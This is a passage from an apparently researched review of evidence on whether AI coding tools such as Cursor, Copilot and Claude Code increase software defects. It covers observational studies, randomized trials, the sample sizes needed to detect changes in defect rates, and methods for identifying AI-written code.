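Hidden adoption usually makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a third of the non-adopters in the invented example secretly start using a similar tool at the same time, and their warnings also reach 1,400. The non-adopting group's average then ends at about 1,183 instead of 1,075, and the estimated effect falls from 30% to 18%.

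Hidden AI use among supposed non-adopters can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the tool raises warnings by only 10% among open adopters, who review its output carefully, but by 40% among hidden users, who don't. The open adopters end at about 1,183 warnings and the supposed non-adopters at an average of 1,218. The study would report that the tool reduced warnings by 3%, although it raised them in every project that used it. Denteh and Kédagni (2022) prove in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* that the wrongly classified group gets zero or negative weight in the estimate, so the result can have the wrong sign. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) shows that bias can also arise because wrongly classified units may have been on a different path even without the treatment.

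To test whether other AI tools had affected the results, He and colleagues separated the 382 adopters that might have used such tools from the 419 that showed no sign of it. The effects were stronger in the second group, as one would expect if earlier AI use had diluted the results. The test was deliberately broad, and counted even a VS Code settings folder as possible Copilot use. But it was applied only to adopters, so the projects matched with them could still include hidden AI users.

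#### Uncertain use and selective adoption

A Cursor configuration file shows that somebody tried the tool, but not how much anybody used it. The estimates therefore average over heavy users and teams that soon stopped using it. He and colleagues looked separately at projects in which the people who edited Cursor files had made at least 80% of commits, and at months in which somebody changed those files. Warnings and complexity rose more in both cases. This supports the interpretation that Cursor caused the increases, but the second check has a weakness because months in which somebody changes the Cursor files are probably also months of heavy development, which would add warnings with or without AI.

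At adoption, the Cursor projects averaged about four times as many pull requests as their matched controls and were younger, at 496 days old on average compared with 681. A few very large projects inflate the pull request gap, and the match was acceptable by the usual convention. Difference-in-differences also removes any fixed gap between the groups. The greater danger is that teams choose when to adopt, and may install Cursor just as they start building something new. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, but comparing those trends would not reveal a surge in activity that began when Cursor was installed.

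One way around this problem is to study adopters who did not choose when to adopt. GitHub's first preview of Copilot, in June 2021, officially supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with the company's open-source projects in others. Projects rarely change their main language, so a team planning a busy summer could not easily have moved into the supported group. The drawback is that the study classified projects by language, not by whether anyone working on them used Copilot.

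One study found 2.4% more rework on pull requests, meaning revisions between submission and merging, in projects that adopted Copilot. Rework is not a count of defects, and reviewers may have been catching problems that would otherwise have reached users. Less active contributors also submitted 17.7% more pull requests, which changed the mix of contributors. Rework could therefore have risen even if Copilot made nobody's code worse.

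### Agents and their configuration files

The Cursor study covers a period when agents were still new. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses nearly the same method on projects that began accepting pull requests from agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It separates projects with no trace of an earlier AI editor from those that already had one.

| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
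|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 401 | 117 |
| Controls | 606 | 73 |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues summarise the results as about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, which is roughly midway between the results for the two groups. The rise in warnings is well supported only in the first group, because the confidence interval for the second runs from about −5% to +49%.

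In the second group, complexity rose without any increase in lines added, so faster growth can't be the reason. But complexity in these projects was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent may have started the rise. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences, which also appear in the warnings, concerning, but they don't consider them widespread enough to show a clear violation of parallel trends.

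An average effect can hide large differences between teams. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the same projects and divided them by whether they had committed files that configure AI tools, such as coding rules for an agent to follow. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, the results were:

| | No configuration files | Configuration files |
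|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |

Chance could explain the difference between the two groups, given the size of the published standard errors, so the results don't establish that a page of rules halves the damage. If we treat the groups as independent and assume no real difference between them, a gap at least this large would arise about 18% of the time for complexity and about 40% of the time for warnings. These figures are rough because the groups share a pool of controls.

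The timing of the rules files is also a problem, because only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group committed their first one before the month the agent arrived. The files were therefore mostly part of adopting the agent, or a reaction to it, rather than an existing habit that could explain the outcome. Teams that write rules may also review more strictly or pay for better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention these possibilities and call their results "hypothesis-generating". A trial could cheaply test whether the files affect the outcome by giving the same rules file to a random half of projects before they start using an agent.

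### More code, but not as much finished work

Companies have code review, deadlines and paying customers, so results from small open-source projects may not apply to them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms with data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, progress on tasks and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

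Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Legal approval, security checks and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, and Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. If they are right, selective adoption is a smaller problem here than in open source, where a developer can install Cursor in an afternoon.

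Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become bigger.

This affects the choice of exposure, the denominator of the defect rate. If code at these firms has as many defects per line as before, 30% more code brings 30% more defects. Because finished work grows by at most 12%, defects per finished task rise by at least 16%, but a study that measured defects per line would find no change.

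*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found an even steeper drop-off from commits to releases among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Users encounter defects only in released software, so counting commits could greatly exaggerate how much more software they are exposed to.

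Chen and Stratton also found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results measure the burden on reviewers rather than defects, because a revision may remove a bug or just rename a variable.

### Reverts and bug fixes

Counts of bug fixes measure defects more directly than warnings or review comments do, but they are hard to interpret. Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits that were bug fixes rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, and the rise may not involve any new bugs. Because Claude Code uses bug-fix words more often than people do, the share would rise by about ten points if Claude Code took over about three quarters of a project's commits.

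*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dated adoption by the first AI conversation developers saved in the project, and found no broad deterioration in code-quality signals afterwards. This date may be late for developers who used AI before they began saving conversations. People who publish their conversations may also be unusually careful.

The most detailed evidence on reverts and bug fixes comes from one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It dated each developer's adoption of AI tools from Cursor and Claude Code usage logs, which should be more reliable as evidence than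 files left in a repository.

Even these logs missed some AI use. Of the 113 developers who seemed never to have adopted AI, 36 had made at least one pull request that the company had labelled as created by AI. When He, Agarwal and colleagues counted these 36 as adopters and corrected some adoption dates, the estimated rise in pull requests increased from 42% to 51%. One would expect the first estimate to be lower, because AI users in the control group reduce the measured difference between the groups.

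The choice of method affected the estimate more. Controlling for everything that changed across the company in a given month reduced it from 42% to 22%. The imputation estimator gave 14% and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Almost everyone at the company had adopted AI by early 2026, which left few people for comparison.

The figures on bugs are mixed. By April 2026, according to the study's models, AI use had raised each developer's output as follows:

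| Type of pull request | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts, which undo an earlier change | 1.4 times |

Developers made more reverts, but reverts made up a smaller share of their work. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of bad code, because the study counts the reverts a developer makes, not how often colleagues undo her changes. For the same reason, the finding that AI-labelled pull requests are less likely to be reverts describes what people use AI for, not how often anyone has to undo AI code.

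The growth in bug fixes could mean that AI code had more bugs or that developers had time to fix old ones. He, Agarwal and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The reported difference between the two effects was 0.3 points (p = 0.78), and extending the period to two weeks changed little.

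This is reasonable evidence against a large increase in bugs that authors quickly notice and fix themselves. The test would miss a bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced after a month, and it couldn't show whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change. The data didn't include the company's issue tracker or incident records, so the study can't show whether customers encountered more failures.

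The number of pull requests per reviewer at the company doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. This shift could have left more defects undetected in all developers' code. Comparing adopters with non-adopters within the company would not reveal that, because automated review reached both groups at about the same time and the method removes any effect they share.

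## Randomized trials of AI coding tools

The main weakness of comparing adopters with non-adopters is that teams choose whether and when to adopt a tool. A randomized trial removes this weakness by assigning the tool by chance, so the groups should be alike on average, even in unmeasured traits.

Researchers who run a randomized trial don't need to detect AI-written code, because they can compare defects between the people or tasks they assigned to AI and the rest, even if no commit names a tool. Some people will ignore their assignment, which usually makes the measured effect smaller. The standard correction divides the difference in defect rates between the two groups by the difference in the share of each group that uses the tool. If 40% of the AI group uses the tool, nobody in the other group does, and the AI group's defect rate is 0.8 percentage points higher, the estimated effect among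 users is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2 percentage points. This assumes that having access to the tool doesn't change the defect rate of people who don't use it.

### Tasks, developers or teams

When researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, each developer does some tasks both ways, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. But the tasks may affect each other. For example, an agent might leave a fault in a payment function, and the developer might later build on that function by hand. If the later change exposes the fault, researchers could easily attribute it to the task done without AI.

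Using AI on one task may also leave developers knowing less about code they later have to edit without it. A randomized trial of 52 developers in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives some support for this, though it measured comprehension and not defects. AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of delegating the work.

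Randomizing by developer rather than by task prevents effects from carrying over from one task to the next, but developers in the two groups still review each other's work. If the AI users' extra pull requests overload reviewers, the defect rate might rise from 5% to 6% in both groups, and the trial would show no difference between them.

Randomizing teams rather than individual developers captures most of this effect, because people mostly review code from their own team. But a company has far fewer teams than developers, so the results are less precise. Teams that share a codebase can still break each other's code.

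### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial that randomized tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

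The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models now long out of date. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If they misjudged whether AI saved them time, their impressions of how it affects bugs may also be unreliable.

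The trial collected little data on code quality. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes revising their work on tasks where AI was allowed and 9 minutes on the other tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues thought the pull requests looked similar in quality, but they did not report how many defects were found after merging.

Strict standards may also have led developers to spend extra time fixing potential defects before merging. More than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to clean up AI code, and developers spent about 9% of their time on the recorded tasks reviewing and cleaning AI output. A less careful team might have worked faster and merged more bugs.

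METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called its data an unreliable signal of how AI affects productivity. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
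| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the new figures understate the gain. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran agents in the background found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

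When developers decline to join a trial or withhold tasks before assignment, the trial covers a narrower range of work, but the comparison within that range is still fair. Dropping a task after learning its assignment is worse because it makes the two groups of tasks different. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them.

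An invented example shows how this could distort a defect rate. Each group has 50 easy tasks, of which 5% have a defect when completed, and 50 hard ones, of which 15% do. AI doesn't affect these rates, so both groups should have an overall rate of 10%. But if developers abandon half of the hard tasks when they can't use AI, the rate in that group falls to 8.3%, and AI appears to cause defects.

Some participants in the newer trial also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. METR doesn't say which condition produced better work.

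### Whether other people can extend the code

AI-assisted code could also lead to defects later, if the next developer finds it hard to understand and makes mistakes when changing it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily other people could extend such code. The experiment took place mostly in late 2024, before agents were common, and 95% of its 151 participants were professional developers.

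In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, either with or without AI. In the second phase, 75 new participants added another feature without AI. Of these, 40 were randomly assigned to start from AI-assisted code and 35 to start from code written without AI.

| After the second phase | Started from AI-assisted code | Started from other code | p-value |
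|---|---|---|---|
| Median time taken | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out effects that would matter to a team. The confidence interval for time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75. With that sample, the trial had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

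They did find a small benefit when the original author was a habitual AI user. In those cases, a Bayesian model estimated that AI assistance raised the final CodeHealth score by 0.10 points (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.19). CodeScene, where Borg works, developed CodeHealth to measure how easy code is to maintain. The score is an average over the whole codebase, weighted by file size, so a developer can raise it by adding a lot of simple code. One AI user in the first phase added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines. About 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and an outside library, and the application received the second-highest score of that phase.

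A more basic limitation is that only the second phase was randomized. In the first, participants used AI if they preferred to, and more of those who did were beginners in Java than of those who didn't. The trial can therefore compare how easy the two sets of code were to extend, but it can't establish that AI caused any difference. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill, though other differences between the groups may remain.

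The experiment also provides little evidence about bugs, because it excluded any solution that failed its acceptance tests. The available failure rates are similar for the two groups. Of the people who started the first task, about 30% of the AI group and 33% of the other group never submitted a working solution, not counting those who formally withdrew. Some of these people may have lost interest rather than failed.

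### Trials inside large companies

Companies can run much larger trials, because they control which employees have access to a tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials from 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. Microsoft randomized access by individual for some developers and by team for others. Accenture randomized it by individual, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave its teams access in a random order. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased the number of completed pull requests by 26% (standard error 10.3 percentage points).

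The trials in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* were registered publicly after they ended (Peng, 2024). The registry entry lists pull requests, commits, builds and the build success rate among the main outcomes, but no count of defects.

A build turns source code into a program that can run, and it fails if, for example, the code doesn't compile. Copilot reduced the build success rate by 17% at Accenture (standard error 7) and by 1% at Microsoft (standard error 4). The combined estimate, a fall of 5.5%, was not statistically significant. Failed builds are also a poor measure of the bugs that users encounter, because the developer sees the failure at once and can fix it before anyone else has the code. Accenture's developers ran 92% more builds with Copilot, perhaps to check its suggestions.

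Cui and colleagues also had code review data from Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, or roughly six percentage points. Comments per pull request rose by 23%, but the standard error was 28, so the increase could easily be chance. They found no evidence that quality had fallen at Microsoft, though they caution that their estimates are noisy.

The rise in approvals is weak evidence that the code improved. Randomization made the two groups of developers comparable, but not the pull requests they chose to submit. If Copilot led developers to submit more small, easy changes, reviewers would approve a larger share even if the tool didn't improve the code. Reviewers can also approve code with bugs.

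Meta has run randomized trials of a tool that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) calls two of them "safety" trials, but they tested whether reviews took longer and whether engineers accepted the patches. That is a much narrower idea of safety than an absence of new bugs.

### Trials that test the finished code

Researchers can measure some defects directly by running tests on participants' code. Borg and colleagues describe a six-week controlled experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, whose code reportedly had fewer bugs and code smells when written with Copilot. The participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, so the result may not apply to changes in a large existing codebase.

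Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, ran a much larger trial in August 2026 at an IT services company in India. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work with no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Participants had seven hours to attempt 14 tasks in a document-management application, and the researchers graded the code with hidden unit tests. Each unit test checks one piece of behaviour, so a failed test is much closer to a defect than a static analysis warning. The registry entry has no results yet.

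The trial's main outcome combines faulty work with unfinished work, because an unsubmitted task scores zero. For example, someone working without AI might submit perfect solutions to four of a session's seven tasks and score 57%. Someone using AI might submit all seven, each earning 80% of the points, and score 80%. The AI user scores higher even though all seven of her solutions contain a fault and the tests find none in the other person's four. The researchers could separate faulty from unfinished work because they record every test result.

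The tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that could affect the comparison. Bennett and colleagues removed any task that the strongest model, given the written instructions, solved on its first attempt, so the remaining tasks are probably harder for AI than a typical sample. After each submission, participants learn how many tests their code passed, which helps them find mistakes they might otherwise have missed.

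About 2,550 of the employees worked in roles such as sales and normally had no coding skills. All of them had access to AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to ask them to program without it. The comparison between AI and no AI therefore depends on the other 4,250 or so employees, 849 of whom were assigned to work without AI.

### How many tasks a trial would need

Even if METR's first trial had tracked every bug, it would have been too small to detect a moderate change in the defect rate. A standard formula gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

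n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of tasks that lead to a defect without AI, and p₁ is the share with AI. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power.

| Tasks with a defect, without AI | Tasks with a defect, with AI | Tasks needed per group |
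|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 23% | 123 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

Split evenly, METR's 246 tasks would make two groups of 123. With groups that size, the trial could reliably have detected an increase from a 10% defect rate only if AI had raised it to at least about 23%. With 400 tasks per group, roughly the size of the newer trial, a rise to about 17% would be enough.

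A rise in the share of tasks with a defect from 10% to 12% is a relative increase of 20%, about the same size as the 19% slowdown that METR detected. But detecting it would take about 7,600 tasks in total, around 31 times as many as METR used. More tasks are needed because every task has a completion time, but only about one in ten in either group has a defect.

Trials need more tasks when defects are rarer. Becker and colleagues say that merged pull requests in the projects they studied rarely contain mistakes. If only 2% did, a trial would need 1,140 tasks per group to detect even a doubling. Incomplete follow-up also increases the number of tasks needed, because it lowers the observed defect rates. If the true rates are 10% and 12% but researchers find only half of the defects, they will see 5% and 6%, and will need 8,150 tasks per group instead of 3,800.

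The formula also treats every task as independent, but some developers consistently make more mistakes than others. If a trial randomizes developers rather than individual tasks, researchers have to multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per developer and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes of the same developer's tasks. With 15 tasks per developer and a correlation of only 0.05, the required number of tasks per group rises from 3,800 to about 6,500, which would take about 430 developers.

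Assigning individual tasks avoids most of this penalty, because each developer's habits affect both groups. However, AI may increase one developer's defects and reduce another's, so a trial with 16 developers provides little evidence about the average effect across developers in general.

Low use of a tool can prevent even a very large trial from detecting its effect. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access to Copilot had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. At that level, a rise from 10% to 12% among users would appear as a rise from 10% to 10.85% in the whole group, and detecting it would take about 20,000 pull requests per group. Microsoft's developers each completed just under one pull request a week before the trial, so each group of nearly 900 would have needed about six months to reach that number, even if every pull request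 were independent. The company ended the trial in April because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

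## Whether researchers can tell which code was AI-assisted

A randomized trial can compare defects without identifying AI-written code, but few trials have measured defects. Most other methods have to sort commits, files or projects by whether anyone used AI on them, and researchers disagree about how to do this. Some accept only explicit traces, such as an agent's name in a commit message. Others infer AI use from the style of the code, because a developer who pastes from a chatbot usually leaves no such trace. A third group thinks neither approach is good enough and tools should log AI edits as they happen.

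### Traces in the repository

Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

| Trace | What it looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent commits under its own name and email address | OpenHands |
| Message signature | The agent adds a line about itself to the commit message | Claude Code |
| Author-name tag | The tool adds its name to the developer's | Aider |
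| Configuration file | The project contains a settings file for the tool | GitHub Copilot |

Each kind of trace reveals only some tools. In data up to December 2024, Aider's tag appeared on 25,215 commits by 355 developers, though only four projects had an Aider configuration file. Cursor's configuration files were in 28,909 projects, but no commits had Cursor's name on them.

Counting only commits from bot accounts underestimates Claude Code's activity by an especially large margin. In the October 2025 data, the combined searches found 850,157 Claude Code commits, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from its bot account. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that no single method is enough, although message signatures alone would have found more than 99% of the Claude Code commits. It is hard to know in advance which trace a tool leaves. An early search of the same data for Replit, another coding agent,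 found only four commits because the search pattern was incomplete. Adding a second phrase raised the total to 312,705.

Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents from December 2024 to July 2025. For those months, they found 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code through commits and 1,915 through pull requests. They calculate that counting only pull requests misses 79% of the repositories found through commits, which implies that about 1,500 repositories appear in both.

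For OpenAI's Codex, pull requests reveal far more repositories than commit traces do. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, and commit traces identified just 37 of them. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, which can erase the agent's name. Their narrow search may also have contributed, since it accepted only two phrases because a broader search for "codex" had matched human commits. The work agents do in pull requests also differs in kind from the work found through commit traces, so a study that uses only one source gets an unrepresentative sample as well as a low count.

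Configuration files can reveal tools like Cursor that leave no trace in commits, but they are weaker evidence of use than commit traces are. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 data, 63.6% also had at least one commit with Claude's name on it. The others may have used Claude without naming it in a commit, or may not have used it at all.

Developers sometimes acknowledge AI use in code comments. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a search for comments such as "by ChatGPT", which returned 82,413 files that might contain AI code. Such comments probably cover only a fraction of AI-assisted code, according to the paper. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search and then removed false matches, such as comments on code that calls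 ChatGPT but wasn't written by it. This left 19,816 of the original 44,616 files. They then identified the function each comment referred to, and a manual check of 100 functions found 87 correct. They still consider it "difficult if not impossible" to separate AI code accurately in complex projects, so they took their examples of human-written code from before each project's first visible use of AI.

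### How reliable the traces are

Khosravani and Mockus checked their methods by labelling 495 search results by hand. The table gives the share that were genuine:

| Trace | October 2025 data | April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Message signature | 75% of 80 | 91% of 95 |
| Author-name tag | 79% of 38 | 87% of 38 |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92% of 50 |

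Some of the wrong author-name matches were people named Claude. The percentages don't show how many of the 850,157 Claude Code commits are genuine, because the samples included similar numbers of results for each agent even though the agents' totals differed widely.

The checks also do not measure recall, the share of all AI-assisted commits that the searches found. Measuring recall would require a complete list of AI-assisted commits, and nobody has one. Khosravani and Mockus therefore treat their totals as minimums.

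Even a genuine trace may not show who wrote the code. Claude Code often ends a commit message with a trailer, a line that names Claude as co-author. The trailer can appear on a commit that the agent wrote alone or on one that a person wrote with a little help. Of 146 genuine message signatures, 7 (4.8%) were AI trailers on human commits, and the rest were on the agents' own commits.

However, the labellers had only the commit message and the project to go by, with no record of who wrote the code. Session logs suggest that authorship is more mixed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from 707 public repositories whose developers use Entire, a tool that saves session logs and links them to commits. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and in 34% the agent and the developer both contributed. In the other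 25% the developer wrote all of it, and the agent did tasks such as explaining code or running Git commands. If a developer asks an agent to commit code she wrote herself, the agent's signature could end up on it.

### Inferring AI use from style

The best argument for inferring AI use from style is that it can cover code with no trace at all. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier for Python functions in three steps:

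1. They collected functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and added some later human examples because coding styles change.
2. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. This gave them human and AI functions that did similar things.
3. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart, using the words in each function and the way data moves through it.

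The classifier scored a randomly chosen AI function higher than a randomly chosen human one 96.4% of the time. Applied to GitHub, it estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by US developers in December 2024. Its estimate for 2020 was close to zero, so it was not mislabeling a large share of human code then, although it may mislabel more now if people have begun to write more like AI.

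By comparison, only 6.7% of commits in March 2026 had visible traces of AI use, even among projects with at least one AI commit. AI use grew rapidly between the two dates, so the much lower later figure is hard to explain unless traces miss a lot. The gap doesn't measure how much they miss, because the two figures cover different populations and use different units.

The main weakness of these classifiers is that they perform poorly on code unlike their training data. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a test containing two million code samples from people and 77 language models. The researchers trained classifiers on solutions to algorithmic problems in three programming languages. On similar code, the classifiers' average F1 score was 0.63. It fell to 0.42 in unfamiliar languages, and to 0.20 when the languages were familiar but the code came from research or general-purpose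 software. Over the whole test, every classifier they trained scored below random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they prompted rather than trained, did better, scoring 0.62 on a sample of the code.

Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier on functions like those it later classified, so it may be more reliable. But neither project shows how well code from current agents can be identified by its style. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024. The 11 model families in *AICD Bench* don't include Anthropic's Claude, and the only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

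Mixed code, which people wrote and AI then completed or rewrote, is even harder to identify. In another part of the test, the best classifier recognized only 39% of it and called 58% fully AI-generated. This error matters little for a study of defects, because both labels correctly imply that AI was involved. The classifier called only 2% of mixed code human. Its errors on human code matter more, since it attributed 23% of that code wholly or partly to AI.

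Tracing bugs to individual lines requires knowing whether a person or a model wrote each line, and detectors are very bad at telling the two apart. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) used language models to replace parts of 4,196 human-written Python files, then tested two detectors on the results. The better detector's top F1 score was 0.48 on blocks of lines and 0.56 on single lines, and the 0.56 was for trivial lines, such as comments and lone brackets.

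One of the two detectors may be little better than random guessing. Its recall ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, where random guessing would score 0.50 if the figures are averages over AI and human lines. They must be averages, because several of the detector's F1 scores are lower than both its precision and its recall. The other detector flagged nearly everything. On non-trivial lines in files altered by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, it caught 99% of the AI lines, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI. Neither detector was built for single lines, so a detector designed for them might do better.

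A classifier's training data can also distort conclusions about where AI code appears. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to label commits in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Its training examples were human code from 2008 to 2010 and AI code that 11 language models wrote for 165 set tasks. A classifier could do well on these examples by learning to tell old code from new, or project code from exercises. Wang and colleagues found that AI mostly writes tests, documentation and boilerplate (routine code that varies little between projects), while people write most of the core logic. A classifier that mistook human boilerplate for AI code would produce the same pattern.

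### Logging edits as they happen

Logging avoids the need to guess. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, calls "detecting" AI code an "anti-pattern". It works as follows:

1. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's.
2. If the developer edits the files between the agent's turns, the extension marks those lines as hers.
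3. When she commits, it attaches a note to the commit listing which agent session wrote which lines.
4. If she later squashes or rearranges commits, it rewrites the notes to match, so a squash merge need not erase the agent's name.

The log covers only supported agents on computers with the extension installed. Code that a developer pastes from a browser chatbot would presumably count as her own.

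Human editing also complicates the record, because the same small edit can lead to different labels depending on when the developer makes it. Suppose an agent writes the faulty delivery-charge line from the earlier example, `if total > 50:`. If the developer renames `total` before committing, the line counts as hers, although the mistake is the agent's. If she renames it in a later commit, the note on the first commit still lists the agent, and a researcher can trace the fault back. If she changes the line while resolving a conflict between two versions of the code, Git AI tries to match the altered line to its original AI author.

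Baumann and colleagues measured how much agent code changes before it is committed. They replayed every file edit in a session in order, tagged each line the agent added, and compared the result with the commit. About 59% of the agent's lines survived, and developers deleted about 30%. The rest of the breakdown suggests that developers directly rewrote only about 3%, so edits such as renaming variables probably hide few AI lines. Baumann and colleagues also checked 100 deletions by hand and found similar code elsewhere in the commit in eight cases. The log would record that code as human-written.

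Logs record how much of a commit the agent wrote, so researchers don't have to rely on a yes-or-no label. Using the static analysis program Semgrep, Baumann and colleagues found 0.12 new security warnings per 1,000 lines in commits written entirely by people, 0.15 in jointly written commits, and 0.47 in those written almost entirely by agents. A yes-or-no label would have hidden the difference between the last two groups. The comparison is rough, however. The overall rate was 0.13, so the commits written almost entirely by agents can have supplied only a few percent of the lines. The other groups must therefore include some enormous commits, which might contain copied or machine-generated files that keep their warning rates low.

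Logs can also show mistakes that never reach the commit history. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, using full transcripts of its 25 sessions. In 14.3% of the cases in which Claude generated code, the program's tests caught an error in that code before the commit. These errors are not defects in the finished codebase, but a team with weaker tests might commit many of them.

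The biggest limitation of logs is that few are public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines two public collections into 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Khosravani and Mockus found AI commits in about 190 times as many projects (315,426) between December 2025 and April 2026 alone.

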